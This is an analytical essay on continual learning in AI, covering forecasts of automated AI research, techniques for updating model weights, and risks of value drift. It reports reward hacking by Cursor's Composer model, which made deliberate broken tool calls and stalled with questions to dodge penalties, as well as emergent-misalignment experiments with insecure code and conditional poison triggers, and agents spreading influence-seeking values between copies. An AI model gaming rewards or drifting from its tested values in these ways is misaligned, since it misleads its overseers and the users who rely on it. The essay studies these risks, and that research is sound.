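If AI can take over AI research while it still learns poorly on the job, it could then help developers solve continual learning. Patel called this sequence very implausible in December 2025, but by November 2026 he expected it to happen.

### Coding first, then learning

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI research could be automated before continual learning is solved, in a reply that the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published beneath Patel's June essay. He agreed with most of the essay. He gave even odds that an intelligence explosion would come by 2028, with superhuman coding early that year. In such an explosion, AI improves AI so fast that years of progress take months. He thought superhuman coding was about as hard as doing a small firm's taxes, which Patel had also forecast for 2028. Their one serious disagreement was over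 human-like learning on the job, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028 and Patel by 2032.

The two dates differ because of an assumption about how fast research will go, not about how hard the problem is. In mid-2025 Patel put human-like learning about seven years away. At the normal pace, research would have covered about two and a half of those years by early 2028. Research would then have to go roughly five times as fast as normal to cover the other four and a half before the end of 2028.

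The weekly and later daily retraining in *AI 2027* is a first step towards such learning. Kokotajlo described this early 2027 version as janky and unprincipled, and said more elegant methods replace it by the middle of that year. A model that gets a lasting weight update every week from its own work already learns continually, if clumsily, so the scenario does not strictly put automated research before continual learning. Its AI researchers improve on an existing method.

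Kokotajlo still held this view in November 2026, when he appeared with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He predicted that limits such as the amount of data models need will "melt away" once AI runs the research.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research before AI matched the best human learners, because developers could work around inefficient learning. His comparison of brains and training runs supports part of this. A brain that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second gets through about 3 × 10²³ in 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. A training run of 10²⁷ operations is then worth

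10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, and used no more computing than they do, one training run could give it about 100,000 years of learning at that level. It would then presumably be far better at AI research than any person, so there would be no period in which AI learned like a person but couldn't do the research. Greenblatt concluded that AI must either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computing on it.

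The second possibility weakens the argument about order. If human-like learning took 1,000 times as much computing per experience, the same run would be worth only about three lifetimes, and AI could learn like a person without being vastly superhuman. The calculation also doesn't account for where 3,300 lifetimes of experience would come from. In AI research, that experience consists largely of experiments, which also need computing. So matching human learners would probably be more than enough to automate the research, but the calculation doesn't show how much less would be enough. Greenblatt relied on his list of workarounds for that.

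### Is research taste learned on the job?

An AI researcher's job may pose the same difficulty as a video editor's. Much of a researcher's value comes from research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run, and people seem to acquire it by working in a lab for years. Mowshowitz noted that people now often name it as the main limit on automation. If people can learn taste only through long experience, and not from notes, then companies need continual learning before they can automate research.

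Patel gave an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the planets on circular orbits around the Sun, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older system. A training program that rewarded accuracy would have favoured Ptolemy's system, even though it was the worse theory. Patel thought ideas like Copernicus's survive because of judgment that scientists cannot put into words, let alone turn into a score for reinforcement learning.

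Nathan Lambert raises a related doubt in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expected models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run but would not make the models dramatically different in nature. As engineering gets easier, research becomes limited by the supply of good ideas.

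The objection is weaker for AI research than for video editing, partly because the company employing the AI researcher also trains it. The company has the code and results of its own experiments and needs no customer's permission to train on them. Retraining could therefore teach the model a good deal about that company's laboratory, even though it teaches a model almost nothing about a single interview show.

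The other is that AI research may need less taste than most science. In the essay of 13 November 2026, Patel argued that mathematicians care about an obscure conjecture mainly for the theory it might lead to, whereas an AI company benefits from any recipe that makes training cheaper, whether or not anyone understands it. Trying a long list of ideas is therefore worth more to the company. Patel's example was the transformer, invented in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already saw the uses of attention. A tireless searcher might have put the pieces together sooner. But a searcher in 2015 would not have known which combination would work, and would have had to pay to test many others too.

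A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that improving a score is easy compared with finding one that measures the right thing and that a model cannot game. Patel replied that AI research has several good measures. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had funded that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and the improvements in data came mostly from filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can filter and generate text without being experts in the subjects it covers.

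The harder problem for continual learning may be how long a good test takes. Measuring what an editor has learned after six months takes at least six months, unless a simulated job is an adequate substitute. Automated researchers could run many trials at once and practise on short tests such as new games, where GPT-6 Astra already needs fewer actions than most people. But they would still have to find out whether a method that wins at games also produces a good editor. Two rounds of six-month trials would take a year, so Kokotajlo seems optimistic in expecting flexible learning to follow later in the same year, at least for the kind of learning Patel wants.

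### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tracked a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

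METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Progress had become 90% faster, and 80% of that increase is 72 percentage points. By that guess, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. This is far below the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo's 2025 dates imply, but it could grow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more data.

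The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which need the least taste. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball of OpenAI mentions critics who think Anthropic's rising spending on computing explains its progress. METR's finding only partly answers them, because it covers the computing used for training but not for experiments or research agents.

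Even if the estimate is right, people were still directing the work. METR learned that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon do more by itself. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People probably overrate such gains. But if we take the figure at face value, progress would run 1.7 times as fast if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 55% as slow as before:

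1 / (0.55 + 0.45/12) ≈ 1.7

The slow part of AI research might be choosing experiments, waiting for computers to finish them, or both. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. We should expect this if the limit is taste in choosing experiments. The researchers learn on the job, and AI carries out their ideas faster. METR's result therefore shows that research can speed up a good deal without continual learning, but it doesn't show that research can be done without people.

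The writer Ramez Naam takes a more sceptical view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that real research is messier than benchmarks, and that AI can handle only much shorter research tasks than influential forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend would predict.

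Google's leaders nevertheless sounded confident in October. Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, as the blogger therandomarchivist recounts in *2027*.

These remarks are consistent with Naam's data, because AI can speed up research by taking over many short tasks even if people still have to do the long ones.

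Patel's essay cites two measures of how much researchers use AI, which can rise steeply without research going much faster. Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth in one summer.

### Forecasts after METR's report

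Except where the table gives a chance, forecasters thought these events at least as likely as not by the date shown.

| Forecast | AI research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Superhuman coding by early 2028 | Human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | No date | Human-like learning on the job by 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 that AI can automate all white-collar work |
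| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human researchers within a couple of years | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About a 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert | Full automation by 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved back and forth before November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasts. Then Lifland's date for the automated researcher moved up from about 2030 to 2027. METR's report was the group's largest reason for that change, so their forecast and METR's estimate should not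 be counted as independent evidence.

Patel has changed his forecast since 2025, but he still thinks that poor learning makes models less productive and that they are worse than people at almost everything. He now expects AI with narrow skills to be enough to automate AI research, and that research to then produce the skills AI still lacks. In his view, GPT-6 is still narrow, but it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates those two models, and to produce systems as generally capable as people within a year of something like GPT-7 or GPT-8. He therefore still considers continual learning necessary for AI to hold most jobs, but no longer for it to automate AI research and so set off the transformation.

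The last part of this argument is the weakest. Patel says that all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did not produce a model that could be his video editor, so a second jump of the same size might not either. Success is more likely if the automated researchers work directly on continual learning, and a company that wants to sell AI workers has a strong incentive to assign them to it. If they succeed, continual learning would arrive within months, leaving little time to study how systems that have it drift.

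Erdil doubts that automated research would set off such a rapid loop. AI would have to use a fixed stock of computing and real-world data so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress took six months. He put the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an economic reason for the same doubt, which is Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each further step takes more work. A company might then automate most of its researchers' work and get only a moderate speed-up, in which case continual learning would take years of fairly ordinary research.

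Erdil's forecast is long even though he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, by the end of 2027. Some of those games take a person a hundred hours to learn. He evidently thinks AI can master them more than a decade before it can do every job.

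## How close is learning in the weights, and would companies adopt it even if it were not needed?

At least one company already updates a model's weights while customers are using it, as often as every five hours. Researchers have also published several ways to teach a model something new without making it forget much of what it knew. They have made more progress on reducing forgetting than on getting a model to work out what it should learn from a few weeks at one firm, as Patel's video editor would have to.

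### Learning from everyone who uses a model

Developers usually train coding models in simulated software projects. A simulation can copy the user's computer quite faithfully, but not the person giving the instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users instead:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer's work.
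2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all of Composer's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant loss of ability.

In trials with users of Composer 1.5, this raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and made the model 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but Cursor can run the cycle several times a day.

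Because the cycle is short, Composer trains almost entirely on the current version's own work, which is called on-policy training. This tends to cause less forgetting than imitating work from other sources, since it mostly changes how often a model does things it can already do. The tests in step 4 catch some of the remaining forgetting, but only in the abilities they cover.

The rewards have caused more trouble. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, which is probably true, but someone at Cursor still had to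 notice the problems.

Composer also learns the same thing for everyone. Patel explains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this is typical because weight updates need many examples. Companies have therefore used them where millions of people supply the same kind of feedback. Cursor's autocomplete model, for instance, learns from over 400 million requests a day which suggestions users accept. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but a weekly interview show would produce far less feedback than autocomplete users do.

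### Changing only a few weights

With much less data, an update can easily do more harm than good. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduce the harm by changing very little of the model. They replace part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. As in attention, each slot has a key and a value, but here both are weights learned in training. Each token uses only a few dozen slots.

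To teach the model a fact, the researchers write several paraphrases of it and count which slots the model uses as it reads them. Some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge, so the method gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new text used the slot, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000 in the experiments), and n(i) is how many of those batches used it. A slot that every batch used scores zero however often the new text used it, because log(1) is zero. The training program then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

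Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then measured how much its score fell on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89% after training all the weights, 71% with low-rank adaptation, and only 11% with the sparse method, which taught the facts just as well. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds sparse memories to already-trained models and also finds little forgetting.

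But people chose the facts and wrote them out as true statements. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could simply look such facts up. They hope the method will also let coding agents learn from their mistakes, but they haven't tested this.

### Training on the text a model reads

A model can also treat whatever it reads as training material. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that can look back at only the last 8,000 tokens, and has to store anything older in its weights. It reads 1,000 tokens at a time, tries to predict each one, and then updates its weights:

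Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × gᵢ

Wᵢ is the model's weights after batch i, gᵢ is the average gradient of the prediction error on that batch (the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest), and η is the step size. Updating an ordinary model this way helps only slightly, so the researchers also run these updates during the original training to find starting weights from which they work well.

At 128,000 tokens, their model with 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than a standard model with the whole text in its context, and ran 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* puts the speed advantage at 35 times for 2 million tokens. The tradeoff is poor recall of details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the standard model found it 99% of the time and theirs found it 6% of the time. An editor with this kind of memory might get a good sense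 of the show but forget the name of next week's guest, so it would still need notes.

To protect older knowledge, the method updates only part of the last quarter of the layers and keeps a second component in each of those layers fixed. More testing would be needed to know whether this protection lasts for months. The model returned to the same starting weights for each new text, so its learning did not carry over from one text to the next. In these experiments, the method was a way to handle long context with less compute.

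No person has to supply feedback, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next token. But Patel points out, about training of this general kind, that a worker doesn't get better by memorising a transcript of the day. An AI editor that learned to predict its own sessions would learn to predict its bad cuts as well as the host's corrections. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model might train on its own filtered or rewritten version of what it has read, but it would then have to judge what was worth keeping.

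### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation takes advantage of how well models learn in context. Distillation means training one model to match another's predictions. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student:

1. The student receives a task, x, and attempts it.
2. The teacher receives the same task along with an expert's example, c.
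3. For each token of the student's attempt, the training program compares the probabilities that the two assign to possible next tokens.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In the basic version, the quantity to reduce is the average of

log[π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)]

over the student's own attempts y, where π is the probability that the model gives to an attempt. It is zero when the student behaves as if it had seen the example. The method limits forgetting because the student trains on its own attempts and the teacher is nearly the same model, so the target is never far away.

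Shenfeld and colleagues used their method to teach one model three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill began to fade when training on the next one started. They also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It then got 89% of questions fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a model that had the relevant article in its context. The method took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. It did not help a model with 3 billion weights, which learned too poorly in context to be a good teacher, but its advantage grew from four points at 7 billion weights to seven at 14 billion. If that trend continues, the largest models would benefit most.

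Later work is less encouraging. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that a version of self-distillation forgot more than a standard form of reinforcement learning, and sometimes collapsed, because teacher and student amplified each other's errors. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, so this doesn't contradict their main result. Self-distillation may be the better choice when there are examples to learn from, and reinforcement learning when there is a reliable score.

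An interview show usually has neither. Patel proposes replacing the expert's example with everything the model has seen in a long working session, so that the fresh model learns to act like the experienced one. That removes the need for an expert, but the model must have learned the right lessons during the session. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra mistook missing answers for a finding, and this procedure would have trained that mistake into its weights.

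### What weight updates add to a good context

The most useful comparison so far of learning in context and learning in the weights is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego. They gave a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings: a software project, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory of earlier tasks and 49.4% with the best way of keeping past attempts in its context. Adding reinforcement learning in the weights raised this to 51.6%. Self-distillation helped in some cases and hurt in others.

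Context accounted for over 20 points of the improvement and weight updates for about two. With past attempts in context, the model spent less time looking things up, but it often stopped inspecting the current task and checking its answer. Updating the weights with reinforcement learning restored some of that inspection and checking. This suggests that context is good for facts about a workplace and weight updates are better for habits, but each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, and habits may matter more over six months.

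All these methods need something outside the update to determine what is worth learning. In the Apple study, this was a grader supplied with each task. A host who tells the editor that an introduction is too long could mean this introduction, every introduction, or only those with this sort of guest. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to learn each change only for the situations in which it applies, and treats some messages as no good reason for a lasting change. Patel imagines a user giving a thumbs up or down after a week's work, which would show whether the week went well but not which of a hundred decisions helped.

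Simulated practice might make up for scarce feedback. In Patel's most speculative idea, which he calls "dreaming", a model builds a simulation of its workplace and trains there overnight. The game-playing system EfficientZero did something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it simulates dozens of games for every real step. But a simulated host would have to share the real host's tastes, which the editor would still be trying to learn.

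### Forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if it means learning in the weights. In August, Patel described such learning as a future development, and in November he still held that current models lacked basic learning abilities. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced "Active Memory", which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next, but mentioned no weight updates. Leading laboratories could be using weight updates internally. Douglas would have a better case on the broader definition, since models have become much better at learning within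 a session, as GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games show.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the parts of a solution already exist and developers only have to combine them at scale. Its main examples come from Google. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its weights when its input is surprising. Nested Learning extends this to a whole model, with some parts changing quickly to take in new information and others changing slowly to preserve the old. A Llama model adapted in this way learned two rare languages in turn and kept nearly all of the first, whereas a model using ordinary in-context learning lost it.

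The essay predicted that these techniques would reach leading models fairly soon. But the largest model that Google trained from scratch on the Nested Learning design had 1.3 billion weights, and the computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". One reader of the essay thought the designs might already be good enough, and that the missing part was training data. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and improving. Records of agents at work could fill that gap, and companies now have a great many of them. Researchers do seem to have methods for limiting forgetting that leading models don't yet use, but far fewer such methods for deciding what to learn.

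Patel guesses that by the end of 2027 an AI will work alongside someone for a week, then update its weights with what it learned if the person approves.

### Why companies might adopt it anyway

Cursor updates Composer's weights because the updates make it a little better, even though Cursor did not need them to sell a coding tool. Larger companies have the same reason to update their models' weights.

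On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel predicted that having the best model would become a bigger advantage, because that model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and improve further. A company that delayed a release would then miss some of that learning. Patel's example was Anthropic's Mythos, which staff used from February but the public could not use until June. If models learned mainly from use, a competitor with a slightly worse model could use those four months to catch up.

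Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If the first agent had spent months learning about the firm, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the AI company could charge more. Patel expects large customers to anticipate this and resist, unless the learning is useful enough that they accept the terms.

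The lock-in might be weaker than Patel thinks, because AI companies replace their models every few months and would have to redo each customer's weight updates for the new model. Unless they can do that cheaply from saved sessions, customers would lose what the old model had learned at each upgrade, and might prefer to keep that knowledge in notes.

### The cost of a personal copy

Patel's estimate that a personal set of weights could be over 100 times less efficient to run follows from how chips handle requests. To produce each token, a chip must fetch weights from memory and calculate with them. For a single request, the fetching takes far longer than the calculating. Companies therefore fetch the weights once and use them for many requests at the same time, which is called batching.

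A user with a private copy has nobody to share the fetching with. The penalty is smaller than the 2,400 requests in Patel's ideal batch for DeepSeek-V3, because that model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, while a large batch uses nearly all of them between its requests. That gives a penalty of roughly

2,400 × 37 / 671 ≈ 130

which fits Patel's figure. A large corporation could avoid the penalty by filling its own batches, and updates that all customers share, like Cursor's, don't incur it at all.

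Small personal layers on top of shared weights take less compute to run, but training a set for every user takes a lot. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate network to produce the layers. Their method keeps a compact summary of each user, updates it after new interactions and generates the personal layers in a single step, however long the user's history is.

Such layers could stay on the user's own device, which would help with privacy. But the AI company would then learn nothing from that user, so it would have much less reason to want weight updates. Pooling lessons from many firms would let the company keep learning from its users, but it raises the same confidentiality problem as sharing notes between those firms.

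### Losing the single tested version

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, think the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, rather than computing or forgetting. Test results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular file, and any change to the weights produces a different file. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart similarly says that companies trust fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today.

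Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution that lets a firm remove an update at any time by subtracting it. Developers often release models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. During training, the researchers keep each weight within the range that rounds to its released level, so rounding the weights again recovers the released file exactly. In one run, a model with 8 billion weights learned six batches of facts in turn, and the researchers issued a new compressed file after every second batch to make room for more. The model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch, but its recall of newly taught material fell from 76% to 38% over the run. The updated model still behaves differently from the tested one, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old test results apply to it, so the firm has to test every update.

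How much this matters depends on the customer. Cursor can run automatic tests every five hours because a programmer will usually spot a bad edit. A hospital that needs outside approval for each version could not keep up with that schedule, and might pay for a model that stays fixed. Shared updates will therefore probably spread first in products like coding tools, where feedback is plentiful and mistakes are easy to undo. Private copies for very large firms will probably come next. The interview show would get a model that learns from everyone's videos, and would probably still keep a file about its host.

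## Does behaviour drift more when a system learns in its weights than when it learns from notes?

An AI editor that updates its weights on everyone's videos and also keeps notes about its host could drift through either kind of learning. Notes can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, sometimes suddenly, so it can drift even when its weights are fixed. Weight updates are more worrying mainly because they affect more of what a model does, people can't read them, and it is hard to remove one bad lesson while keeping the good ones.

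The argument over whether continual learning is necessary is largely about whether AI companies will have their systems learn from notes or through weight updates. If notes were safe and weight updates were not, someone who agreed with Amodei would have much less reason to worry about drift than someone who agreed with Patel.

### Three ways for values to change

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series on AI agents that learn continually, describes three ways a system's values might change after release.

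One source of drift is training on work that nobody chose with the model's values in mind. A developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model learns from whatever customers ask it to do. The essay compares this with how jobs can change people: those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. The AI editor's habit of cutting guests' caveats could arise in the same way. Tasks that last for weeks might also train a model to pursue distant goals more single-mindedly.

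An agent might also revise its own aims after thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person with ordinary moral views does this if they become a utilitarian and decide that only total welfare matters. A conflict between aims could prompt the change, for instance when the host wants a livelier clip and honesty requires a duller one. A philosophical discovery could also prompt it. Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity is just psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future while being indifferent to other people's.

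The essay argues that even an agent that only thinks about how to reach a goal will have the habit of questioning goals, because planning involves constantly judging smaller ones. It acknowledges that this habit may not extend to the agent's deepest aims, and that other researchers disagree about what would trigger a change in those aims. Continual learning makes the issue more serious because the agent keeps its conclusions.

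Values could also spread between copies of a model, or between different models that share a memory. Alex Mallen argues that the values most likely to spread are those that make an agent want lasting influence, because only they give it a reason to shape what later copies value. This spread may be more dangerous through text than through weights. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can reproduce itself by copying the files and starting a new agent with them, without stealing any weights.

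Overall, though, weight updates are the greater worry in the essay, because they are more likely to be unbounded and opaque. An unbounded update can take a system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Both differences are matters of degree, since a developer can limit how far the weights move, and a memory bank made of numbers is about as hard to read as a change in the weights.

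### Drift as entropy

Behaviour might drift even without these pressures, because changes accumulate. Developers try to give a model values they consider acceptable, but there are far more ways for values to be wrong than right. If every update moves them slightly and at random, most sequences of updates will lead away from the values the developers chose. On this view, drift resembles entropy, and a system that keeps changing will lose its original values unless someone keeps restoring them.

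In the simplest model, each update moves behaviour by a random step with mean zero and variance σ². After n updates, the expected squared distance from the tested version is nσ², so the typical distance is σ√n. That is 10σ after 100 updates and 100σ after 10,000. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations by Lam and colleagues that model drift as random diffusion of this kind. The agents moved away from their starting behaviour at a rate proportional to the variance of their experiences, and the difference became significant after about 1,000 interactions. The survey gives this figure as a rough order of magnitude, since real work may be much more or less varied than the simulations.

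The argument applies to notes as well as weights, but it assumes that the steps are random. Suppose that they also share a slight push in one direction, with an average size of μ. Then

expected squared distance = nσ² + n²μ²

If each update also pushes behaviour in the same direction by only a twentieth of the random step, behaviour ends up about 510 steps from where it started after 10,000 updates, instead of 100. Drift with a direction can be much faster than we would expect from entropy alone. It is also easier to deal with, because a developer can look for the cause of the push and remove it.

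Regular correction makes an even larger difference. If each round of training also undoes 1% of the distance so far, the typical distance from random steps levels off at about seven steps. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding a little character training, which teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants, before each release. Cursor could fit this into its cycle for Composer. But character training may become less effective over time. It probably depends on associations the model learned from human writing, such as that people who promise to be honest usually are, and many updates could weaken them.

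The model's existing values might also limit drift. An agent that cares about accuracy could notice that its habit of cutting caveats misleads viewers, and stop cutting them. The entropy argument is a good reason to expect that values won't last without maintenance, but we can't use it to predict how fast or in what direction they will change.

### Further training that changes too much

The best-known evidence about learning in weights comes from experiments with deliberately bad training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

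A year later, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies. The simplest was to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the researchers' usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when they told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mix.

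In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. With 20% poisonous recipes in the mix, the model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format, about ten times the rate without that format. The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When it trained on its own false answers, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the same instruction,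 and none under a harmless or an opposite one. When it trained on another model's false answers, the rate under the same instruction was 21.6%.

The remedies reduce the damage, but some of it can remain in situations that resemble the original training. An editor that had learned to mislead viewers of one kind of programme might still mislead them while behaving well on all other programmes.

These datasets are artificial, but something similar can happen in commercial training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, using models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a good score). According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting greatly reduced the wider misalignment there, while later training on human feedback left a model misaligned in some contexts. Composer was also reward hacking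 when it deliberately made broken tool calls, so learning from real users can teach a model to do this without anyone intending it.

Emergent misalignment tends to be stronger on prompts that resemble the bad training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each of 822 prompts was to those examples, using the model's internal activity before the training. Then they trained the models and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were. A prompt's distance from the training examples had an average correlation of −0.73 with its evil score across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores are fairly noisy, since GPT-5.4's agreement with human judges was only about 0.6. Format also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same.

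This counts against the entropy argument, at least for updates this strongly biased. It also suggests that before a company trains on a week of customers' sessions, it could estimate which behaviours the training is likely to change.

Less extreme training also seems to push models back towards how they behaved before safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports this effect from the examples that call for the largest weight changes. Leaving those examples out preserved safety well in Qwen models and modestly in Llama 3.1, and the models could still learn their tasks from the rest. A company could automate this filtering, but it might remove some of what the model most needs to learn.

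### Changed behaviour with unchanged weights

An agent with fixed weights would behave on its first day as it does after six months if it were given the same notes and history. In that sense the model never drifts, but customers use the whole system, including its notes and the other agents it works with, and that system can change a great deal.

Conversation alone can make a model's behaviour drift, without any change to its weights. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its choices about what to do. Reading had less effect. After long texts on politics, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political views and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. We might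 want models to change their minds when they hear arguments, as people do, but some of these questions were about whether to help with unsafe requests, where a developer would want the answer to stay the same.

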